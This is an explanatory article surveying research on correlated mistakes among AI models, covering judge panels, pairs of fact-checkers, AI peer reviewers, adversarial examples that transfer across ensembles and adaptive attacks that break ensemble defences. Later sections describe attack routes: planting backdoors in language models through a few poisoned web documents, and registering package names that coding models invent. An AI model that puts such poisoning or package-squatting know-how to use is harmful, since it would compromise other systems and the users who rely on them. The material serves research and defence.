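Human annotators appeared to be much more independent than the models. For each item in the first three tests, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 that people had given. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

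Some of this advantage comes from how Kohli defined a mistake. The correct label was the one most of the 100 annotators chose. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake becomes the correct label, and a model that reads the sentence correctly counts as wrong. This definition rules out shared errors that win the vote among people, but not among models. On the 51 items that all nine models missed, an average of 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. The random draws also treat the annotators as interchangeable, which hides any habit that a person repeats across items.

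The human majority can't explain the whole result, however. The test with chatbot answers has a fixed answer key that doesn't depend on annotators' votes, and there the nine judges were equivalent to even fewer independent ones. They made so few mistakes on this test that errors in the key could account for some of the overlap among them. But all nine also tended to prefer whichever answer came first, a bias unrelated to the key, even though the instructions warned against it.

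Other ways of using human labels can instead make the models look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines comparisons between AI judges and a pooled label from several people. A pooled label is usually steadier than one person's opinion, so a judge compared with it can seem to match or surpass human raters who are compared only with one another. When the researchers measured both against the same standard, humans did better overall on all three benchmarks.

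### Why an earlier study favoured panels

In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single judges. Kohli points out that this compared the panels with the average judge. By that standard, Kohli's own panel of nine judges also succeeds. In the main test, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their vote was right 72.0% of the time. But the vote only tied with the best judge, Qwen3-32B, and in the other three tests it was 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge.

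Both findings can therefore be true. A vote protects a developer from accidentally choosing a poor judge, but a developer who has graded enough answers to know which judge is best may get better results from that judge alone, at a fraction of the cost.

### Two checkers and one false claim

The risk in a single check is easier to calculate than the accuracy of a panel. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that separately decide whether the same claims are true. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

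false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, which is the maximum because the better checker accepts no more than that. Shared errors can therefore let ten times as many false claims past both checkers as independent errors would, even with the same individual error rates.

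When a model with a 10% error rate checks one with a 5% error rate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in about 2.5% of cases (0.5% + 0.3 × 6.5%). The weaker checker then objects to about half of the better model's mistakes. It would object to 90% of them if the errors were independent, and to none if the correlation were at its upper limit.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement across 15 open models from five families, on subjects ranging from number comparisons to film reviews. They obtained each model's verdict both by asking it whether a claim was true and by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity. The probes might have been more independent than the models' answers, since two models can reach the same output by different internal routes.

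After adjusting for how often each method labeled a claim true, the two models' outputs were both wrong on 13.3% of the false claims, and the two probes were both wrong on 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. The models answered without reasoning first, so the figures may be different for checkers that reason at length.

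### Why a second family barely helped

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different family. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered the correlation but had little effect on how many false claims both checkers accepted. They trained two types of probe, which differ in how they draw the line between true and false:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
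| False agreement, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept a false claim in 4% + 0.36 × 16%, or 9.8%, of cases. Replacing one checker to lower the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate only to 8.2%, because the 4% expected from independent errors remains. If the replacement is also slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

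Two of the five families in the study by Gorbett and colleagues contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. When the researchers left out the two models, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. With the first type, mixed pairs kept an advantage of about one percentage point, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

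Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a checker would therefore learn much more from testing the particular pair than from knowing that the two models come from different companies.

### A test that needs no answer key

These measurements require claims that someone has already marked true or false, which people usually don't have when they rely on a checker. Gorbett and colleagues get around this by asking each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

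The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is called the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so they can't be told apart from correct answers without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no set of unlabelled verdicts can give a higher guaranteed minimum without further assumptions about which claims are true. The verdicts also give a guaranteed maximum, the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, but it is too high to be much use. For the models' own answers, it was typically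 71% to 94%, while actual false agreement was 2% to 33%.

On three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, both models accepted the false claim in 8% to 37% of the pairs where they accepted the same claim. Contradictions alone established lower bounds of 2% to 11%. The test can therefore prove that two checkers share a substantial number of mistakes before anyone grades their answers.

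Testing models on pairs of opposite claims can't prove that they share few mistakes. Training a checker to answer opposites consistently removes the contradictions but not necessarily the mistakes, so the minimum error rate the test shows may be close to zero however often the checker is wrong. The claims in each pair also have to contradict each other. If both are true, models that accept both have made no mistake.

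The floor measures how common shared mistakes are, but doesn't identify which accepted claims are false. To find the false ones, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity and used it to rank the claims that both probes had accepted. On the datasets where they could test this, 31% to 48% of the tenth ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The classifier needed graded examples and did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of claim. Probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones ranked the same claims better, so the shared mistakes had no special signature that could be found only by comparing the two models.

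### When AI reviewers assess scientific papers

Peer review is a harder test of independent judgement because reviewers must decide for themselves what to criticise. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with what human reviewers wrote and decided at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the decision by the area chair, who oversees the reviews.

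A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as another person's did. But combining models helped much less than combining people. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. The eight models' reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

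The AI reviewers shifted their judgements together during rebuttal, discussion and decision, and their shared errors persisted. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The standard here is again human opinion, and human reviewers can be wrong about a paper. The measure counts how many human criticisms a model missed, so a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that every person overlooked. The 33% to 47% figure is therefore good evidence that the models overlook the same things, but weaker evidence that their reviews are worse overall.

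*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that almost all the models tested drew more than half of their criticisms of a paper from its appendix. Human reviewers in earlier years drew only 8.4% of theirs from it. Adding more such models to a panel would not correct this shared emphasis. The figure for human reviews has since risen to 27.6%, probably in part because reviewers now use AI to look for weaknesses. If so, human reviews are becoming a less independent check on AI ones.

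In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that AI reviewers offer a narrower range of perspectives than human reviewers. They studied 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers also generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers.

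AI reviewers can, however, differ greatly in strictness and even in which papers they prefer. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. One gave an average rating of 3.95, a borderline reject, and another gave 8.43, close to an accept. Their rankings of the papers correlated at only 0.15 to 0.66. This spread does not show whether the reviewers overlooked the same flaws, so a conference could be wrong to take it as evidence that they were independent.

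*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for AI review. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could devise. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

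In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge reviews written by a Claude model. If the two models value the same qualities in a review, ChatGPT will favour the AI reviews whether or not those qualities help an editor. King and Worthington also asked former journal editors which reviews they preferred, and a bias shared by models can't explain the editors' choices. Li doubts, however, that the editors had read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth.

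King and Worthington's result, if correct, is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues. One AI review may be better than one human review, while a second AI review adds less to the first than a second person would. An editor who wants one good report could reasonably choose differently from one who wants several separate opinions.

Human reviewers can lose their independence in the same way if they start from the same AI report. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that two reviewers who see the same report may investigate the same areas and make the same mistakes. A journal may therefore learn more about a manuscript if it gives the report to only one of them.

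## What if someone searches for the shared mistake?

Most of the rates of shared error measured so far come from ordinary questions, whereas an attacker chooses questions to make the models fail. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more of the 27 missile-defence programs failed together on only 1,255 of a million random tests, or about one in 800. An enemy who knew which inputs caused those failures could send only those inputs.

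The all-wrong rate β is the chance that every member fails on an ordinary user's next question. The risk from an attacker depends on whether an input that defeats the members exists and how much effort it takes to find. If all the members fail on one input in a billion, β will look like zero on any test, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs so little that the difference was hard to see. A classifier had recognised the originals, but it labelled every altered picture in one set as an ostrich.

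Random noise is much less harmful than deliberate changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. It got none of the deliberately altered digits right, although the changes were far smaller.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from 784 pixels, and a small change to each pixel shifts the total by 0.01. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.28. If they all go toward the same wrong answer, they add up to 7.84. For the same reason, averaging across models reduces their random errors but not the errors they share.

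Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an example made for one model often misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues made examples for each of six digit classifiers and tried them on the other five, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them. Examples made for one neural network raised a smaller network's error rate to 20.3%, while larger random noise caused no errors. Some examples even misled networks trained on entirely separate images.

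*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) suggests that models trained for the same task learn roughly the same weights, even from different parts of the data, so the same small change to an input misleads them all. Models that misclassify the same example often choose the same wrong label, which is the worst case for a vote. Ilyas and colleagues later offered another explanation, described in *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Images contain patterns that help predict the right label but mean nothing to people, and models trained on the same images tend to rely on similar patterns. Under either explanation, transfer has much the same origin as ordinary shared error.

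In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether a majority vote protects against examples made to fool one of its members. The five members used very different methods to recognise digits: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule. Of the examples made to fool logistic regression alone, 44.14% misled the vote. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and the decision tree 87.42%, so these two and logistic regression could easily form a wrong majority. The neural network, the most resistant member, never misclassified more than 38.27% of the examples made for any one method, so its worst result was better than the vote's.

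### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They assumed an attacker who knows how the whole system works.

One system combined a classifier for all ten digits with specialists that each handled only some of them. Its designers expected that no altered image could fool every classifier at once, so disagreement would reveal an attack. For every test image, Warren He and colleagues found a small alteration that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists choose the same wrong digit, and the system then gave that digit its highest possible confidence. These alterations had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

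Another system used three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. This is stricter than a majority vote, but evading all three took a change only 60% larger than the one needed to mislead the unprotected classifier, and people still couldn't see it. Depending on the pair of detectors, 18% to 96% of the examples made to evade one also evaded the other. These figures are approximate because He and colleagues started from only 100 images per dataset.

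### Training members to fail on different inputs

If ordinary training gives models the same weaknesses, developers might train the members of an ensemble to have different ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) rewarded members for rating the less likely labels differently from one another. The ensemble appeared to classify 48.4% of altered images correctly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) repeated the test with longer and more varied searches for failures, and accuracy fell to zero.

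Two other ensembles in the same study did little better. One gave each member a different yes-or-no task and combined the answers into a label. The other took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

A similar idea returned in 2024 with "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers of one model that sees the image at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it had mostly hidden its failures from the standard search. The table shows accuracy on altered versions of small photographs from ten classes:

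| Ensemble | Earlier tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members differ on the less likely labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Members have different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | below 5% |
| Several layers and resolutions of one model | 62% | 11% |

The first row allows smaller changes to the images than the other two, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The 11% is a corrected figure based on 100 images. A bug in an earlier version of the retest had allowed changes up to ten times too large.

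These reversals show why a good result against an attacker is harder to trust than a good result on ordinary questions. A model that errs on 2% of a large random sample will err on about 2% of similar questions, but if a search finds no way to mislead an ensemble, a better search may still find one.

Yang and colleagues had more success in making the members' weaknesses differ. They trained each member on images altered to exploit the others' weaknesses. In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the examples that misled one member misled another, compared with 60% to 70% under the 2019 method. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell. But the ensemble still did poorly against an attacker with full knowledge of it, because the low transfer rate applies to examples made for one member, and such an attacker can search for an image that misleads the whole ensemble.

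Researchers have since proposed many variations, several of which *Learning from Peers* (2025) reviews. But making each member stronger can make the members more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that when members became less sensitive to small changes, more examples transferred between them, which weakened the ensemble. It offers a training method that counteracts this. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared 36 image models and found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered images, also increased transfer. Examples made for models trained this way transferred better than examples made for standard ones.

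Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list adversarial training as one of three approaches that have held up. Another is to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. The third, randomized smoothing, is itself a vote. One model classifies perhaps a thousand copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the answer.

This vote works because the attacker can choose the image but not the noise. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label would get a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

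σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the cumulative bell curve, so a p of 84% gives 1. With σ at 0.5, the image is then safe against any change smaller than 0.5. A thousand copies only provide an estimate of p, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It also protects only against small changes. If the model mislabels the original image, the vote will reliably return the same wrong label.

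*CEAR* (2026) combines this kind of guarantee with members trained to differ, and reports protection against larger changes than earlier ensembles offered. Ordinary voting gives no such guarantee. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. Ensembles averaged 87% balanced accuracy on the robustness tests, and some single models did better.

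### How often transfer fails

Many adversarial examples mislead only the model they were made for. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images to mislead one network, ResNet-50, then tested them on other models. With a basic method, the images misled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, the similar network VGG-16 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a different design, only 7.5%. With one of the best newer methods, the rates rose to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the vision transformer. A low rate on other models may therefore reflect a weak method rather than differences between the models.

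Transfer was even rarer in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which altered harmless images so that moderation models would flag them as unsafe. The images succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the targeted model and 0.7% to 3.7% on others. The study attributes the low transfer to differences in the component that turns an image into numbers. However, the hypothetical attacker was a competing company that wanted to leave its own model unaffected, so it had no reason to seek transfer.

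*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found a similar contrast in image classifiers. Changes to the image misled other classifiers about as often as the original one, or slightly less. Changes to a classifier's internal layers usually failed to mislead other classifiers, which suggests that each model encodes the same image in its own way.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found some transfer between every pair of ballot-reading models it tested, but the rate for one pair was only 0.6%. The study counts every misclassified example as transfer, so a rate that low may consist of mistakes the model would have made without an attack.

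An attacker also can't easily tell which examples will transfer. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found this nearly impossible to predict for a single example and an unfamiliar model. This unpredictability protects a system well against a single attempt, but much less against repeated ones. If each example has an independent 3% chance of misleading a second model, there is a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred will succeed.

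Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the weakness of a whole group of models. They look for the fewest altered versions of an image that together mislead a chosen share of the group, and divide that count by the number of models to get a score. If the group has 20 models and the chosen share is 85%, the versions must together mislead 17 models. The score is 0.05 if one version misleads all 17, and 0.5 if it takes ten.

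Among digit classifiers, the group with the most varied designs and training had the highest scores. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained 20 of these varied models further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. The number of versions needed to mislead 85% of the models fell substantially, but each model alone was hardly easier to mislead, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change. The scores are estimates because a search may miss a version that misleads more models.

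### Corrupted documents in shared training data

Attackers may also be able to create a shared weakness. If several developers collect the same web pages for training, someone who changes those pages could put the same fault into all of their models. The fault can be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The models would behave normally on ordinary questions, so measuring how often they fail together on those questions would not reveal the backdoor.

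*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts that number at only 250. Further training on clean text weakened the effect somewhat.

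*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to cause one type of fault. Filtering the data is an imperfect remedy, because automatic rules miss many bad documents and remove some good ones, and nobody can read all of it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) explains why widely used collections are vulnerable to tampering. Their publishers often don't distribute a fixed copy, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, so developers download the material from the web themselves, and it may have changed since the collection was compiled. The 2026 survey estimates that it would cost around $60 to corrupt 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The 2023 paper reports no known real attack of this kind, and its researchers added a check to a popular download tool so that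 users can detect altered files.

In the experiments on training text, researchers trained their own models and found that a few documents can corrupt models of different sizes. The experiments do not show that the same documents have ever caused the same fault in several companies' products. Developers select and filter web pages differently, so a document may enter one model's training data but not another's.

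### Package names that several models invent

Attackers can exploit some shared mistakes without any tampering. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers harmful code under such a name, anyone who follows the model's advice will install it. If several models invent the same name, one registration can reach the users of all of them.

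Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this happens. In April 2026, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each received the same 39,969 programming requests. Churilov later checked the packages they named against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model named them.

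Of the 2,282 package names the models invented, 104 were invented by all five. These 104 make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the 6,363 times a model mentioned an invented package. The most frequently invented names are therefore much more likely to be shared than the count of names suggests.

For each pair of models, Churilov also divided the number of names that both had invented by the number that at least one had invented. The average was 22%. The highest figure, 34%, was for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. The two Claude models had one of the lowest, at 18%. These figures compare complete lists of names and don't measure how often two models invent the same name in reply to the same request, so a vote on each request might remove some of the shared names. An attacker still benefits from the overlap as long as users of each model eventually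 see the name.

Churilov suggests that the overlap arises because tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name and because models may apply a naming pattern where it doesn't belong. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. Grading errors can also make models appear to share mistakes. An earlier version of the study reported 127 shared names, but 26 of the entries came from correct code that refers to a real package by a different name.

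It is unclear whether this overlap is growing. In an earlier study, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. But the 16 included many weaker models, which invented far more names.

Few people seem to have registered the invented names so far. Churilov found that about 1% had become real packages within roughly six months. The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, yet people registered only one of the 104 published names, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Python's registry also blocks some names, and its security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names on the earlier list.

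The danger is still real, because at least 23 of the names that the models recommended had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. After the experiment, someone also registered a malicious package under another invented name. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough to show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gave 300 requests to coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names that its detector flagged as invented already existed in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

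## What reduces shared error in practice?

A developer can choose models whose mistakes overlap less, give each model different information, check their answers by some means other than a vote, or bring in people. The first two methods have mostly produced small gains. A check that doesn't rely on the models' judgment can do more, because it can reject a wrong answer that they all give.

### Why the most accurate models may not form the best ensemble

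*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that, for yes-or-no questions, the best ensemble of any given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors overlap, the second most accurate model may add little beyond another vote for the first one's mistakes.

The paper's selection method therefore adds one model at a time, always the one whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. If models err equally often whether the right answer is yes or no, the new information from a candidate is

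gain = I(Y; X) − I(X; X_S) + I(E; E_S).

I(A; B) is the information, in bits, that A and B share. The first term measures the information the candidate's answers X share with the right answers Y. The second subtracts the information X shares with X_S, the answers of the models already chosen. The third adds back the information the candidate's errors E share with the chosen models' errors E_S, because a known pattern of errors helps in working out the right answer from the votes.

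If the first member is right 80% of the time, an exact copy of it would add 0.278 − 1 + 0.722 = 0 bits. A model that is right only 70% of the time but errs independently would add 0.119 − 0.042 + 0 = 0.077 bits, so it is the better second member. Adding it doesn't change any decisions, because the ensemble still follows the more accurate model whenever the two disagree. But two independent models with 70% accuracy can outvote one with 80%.

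In a test with 12 models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions, the five models this method chose were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The most accurate models came mainly from OpenAI, while the method chose two from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in the one run for which the paper lists the chosen models, so running four more models removed only about half a percentage point of error. The method also learned from about 6,700 graded questions, far more than most teams have.

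### How variety can lower accuracy

One method in the same experiment used only the first two terms, so it penalised all agreement. The third model it chose was GPT-4.1-nano, the eleventh most accurate of the twelve, and the method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Accurate models often give the same correct answer, so a method that avoids agreement tends to choose weak models.

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, shows that a common measure of diversity closely tracks the models' average error rate. The measure is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, which equals twice their average error rate minus the share that both get wrong. Two independent models that each err 10% of the time score 20 − 1 = 19%. Two that each err 40% of the time score 80 − 16 = 64%, so they look more than three times as diverse. But a majority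 vote of three independent models is wrong 2.8% of the time if each errs 10% of the time, and 35.2% of the time if each errs 40% of the time. In groups of three real models, the measure correlated with the members' average error rate at 0.97 to 0.99.

Kim tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. Yet a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95% of groups on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions about supplied documents. On average, the two other members wrongly outvoted the best one about three to four times as often as they corrected it. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups, respectively.

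Fortuna and Bertalanič also found in their numerical estimates that a team's error was much more closely related to its members' accuracy than to how strongly their errors correlated. Among teams of five different models, team error had a correlation of 0.98 with the members' average error and −0.10 with the correlation between their errors. Anyone choosing models for a team should therefore compare error overlap only among models of similar accuracy.

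Measuring models' errors is a better way to choose ensemble members than relying on brand names or specialities. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried eight ways of choosing members from 23 models for difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4 made errors very similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, while the older Qwen3 models made different ones. A general Llama model did better in physics and chemistry than versions trained specially in those subjects.

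Marjanović and colleagues compared each group's vote with its best model voting over five of its own answers. Adding models nearly always lowered accuracy, and groups from a single family did best, though usually only by losing the least accuracy. This doesn't show that related models make more independent mistakes. On the hardest test, voting over its own answers raised the best model's accuracy from 29.4% to 32.2%, so a mixed group had to beat a baseline that already had less random error.

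Overlap also changes with the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models across repeated runs. Their correlations were between −0.45 and −0.20 on a molecule-design task, and between 0.38 and 0.50 on a route-planning task. A team that picked these three models for their variety on molecule design would have had much less variety on route planning.

### Choosing members by compressing their text

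Measuring overlap in errors normally requires graded answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead compare how models write. A file compressor saves space by exploiting patterns that recur. If two responses x and y share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With C for compressed size, the distance between them is

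(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,400, the distance is 0.4. Identical texts score near 0 and unrelated ones near 1.

The length of a response and how often each character appears in it also affect this figure. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances could predict. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the writing.

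Researchers calculated how much pairs of models differed in structure from the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. On all ten, pairs that differed more in structure gave the same wrong answer less often, after allowing for accuracy and for how much their responses differed in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the structural difference was held fixed.

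Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most varied of the 501,942 possible groups of five. Under majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. On the remaining questions, no answer got three votes.

This is good evidence that the measure captures something about shared mistakes, since the open-ended prompts were unrelated to the test questions. But the comparison was with other ensembles, not with the best single model. The selection also ignores accuracy, so a team still needs graded answers to keep weak models out. The result also depends on the compressor, and was weaker with common ones such as gzip.

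### Different evidence

Models that read the same misleading document can make the same mistake even if they would otherwise differ. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast real events. They gave every copy the half of the documents most relevant to the question and divided the other half among the copies.

In a simplified model, part of each copy's error comes from the shared documents and part from its private ones. If the two sources are equally noisy, the private parts are independent, and s is the weight of the shared documents, the correlation between two copies' errors is

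s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

This is 1 when the copies share everything and 0.5 when s is 0.5. Real copies are more alike than this because they are the same model.

The copies forecast, exchanged arguments along with the full text of the documents they cited, and forecast again. They didn't see one another's probabilities. The table gives the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better, on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from a second set, FutureX:

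| | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities visible | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Partly different documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| The overall share of "yes" outcomes as every forecast | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to dividing the evidence. The table supports this on FutureX, but on Polymarket hiding the probabilities was enough to produce the whole gain. Both changes can make errors less correlated. When the copies shared all the documents and saw each other's forecasts, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Their forecasts stayed further apart when the evidence was divided.

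The method used about 20% less input text than a debate in which every copy read everything. It works only if the private documents contain something about the answer that the shared ones lack, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes. In that researcher's test, copies with different clues rarely mentioned all of them. Li and colleagues' system avoided part of this problem by passing on each cited document in full.

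### Different training, instructions and tools

The evidence that varied training reduces shared error is weaker. *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to classify psychological defence mechanisms in text. Its developers trained five copies of one model, each on a different four fifths of the examples, so any two copies shared three quarters of their training examples. Voting among them raised the score from 0.315 to 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is large, but it may come from removing errors that depend on the particular training sample, and the scores don't show how many mistakes all five copies shared.

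Changing only the random seed does little to reduce shared error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained in the same way with different seeds had errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only 0.11 of an independent vote to a panel.

Varying the prompt helped in one study of proof checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had models check mathematical proofs with twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness. Combining the twelve verdicts gave more accurate and consistent results than repeating the best prompt twelve times, and the verdicts were less correlated. Merging all twelve prompts into one did no better than a basic prompt. But when ensemble members used different methods to make numerical estimates, the gain could have been due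 to chance. Separate prompts may work better for checking because each can direct a model to a flaw the others would miss, whereas estimates made with different methods still rely on the same faulty knowledge.

Tools can supply information that no prompt can. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) distinguishes new evidence from another turn of conversation, and cites research in which models corrected themselves better with feedback from tools than by rereading their own work. If several models miscount the letters in a word, a short program will count them correctly.

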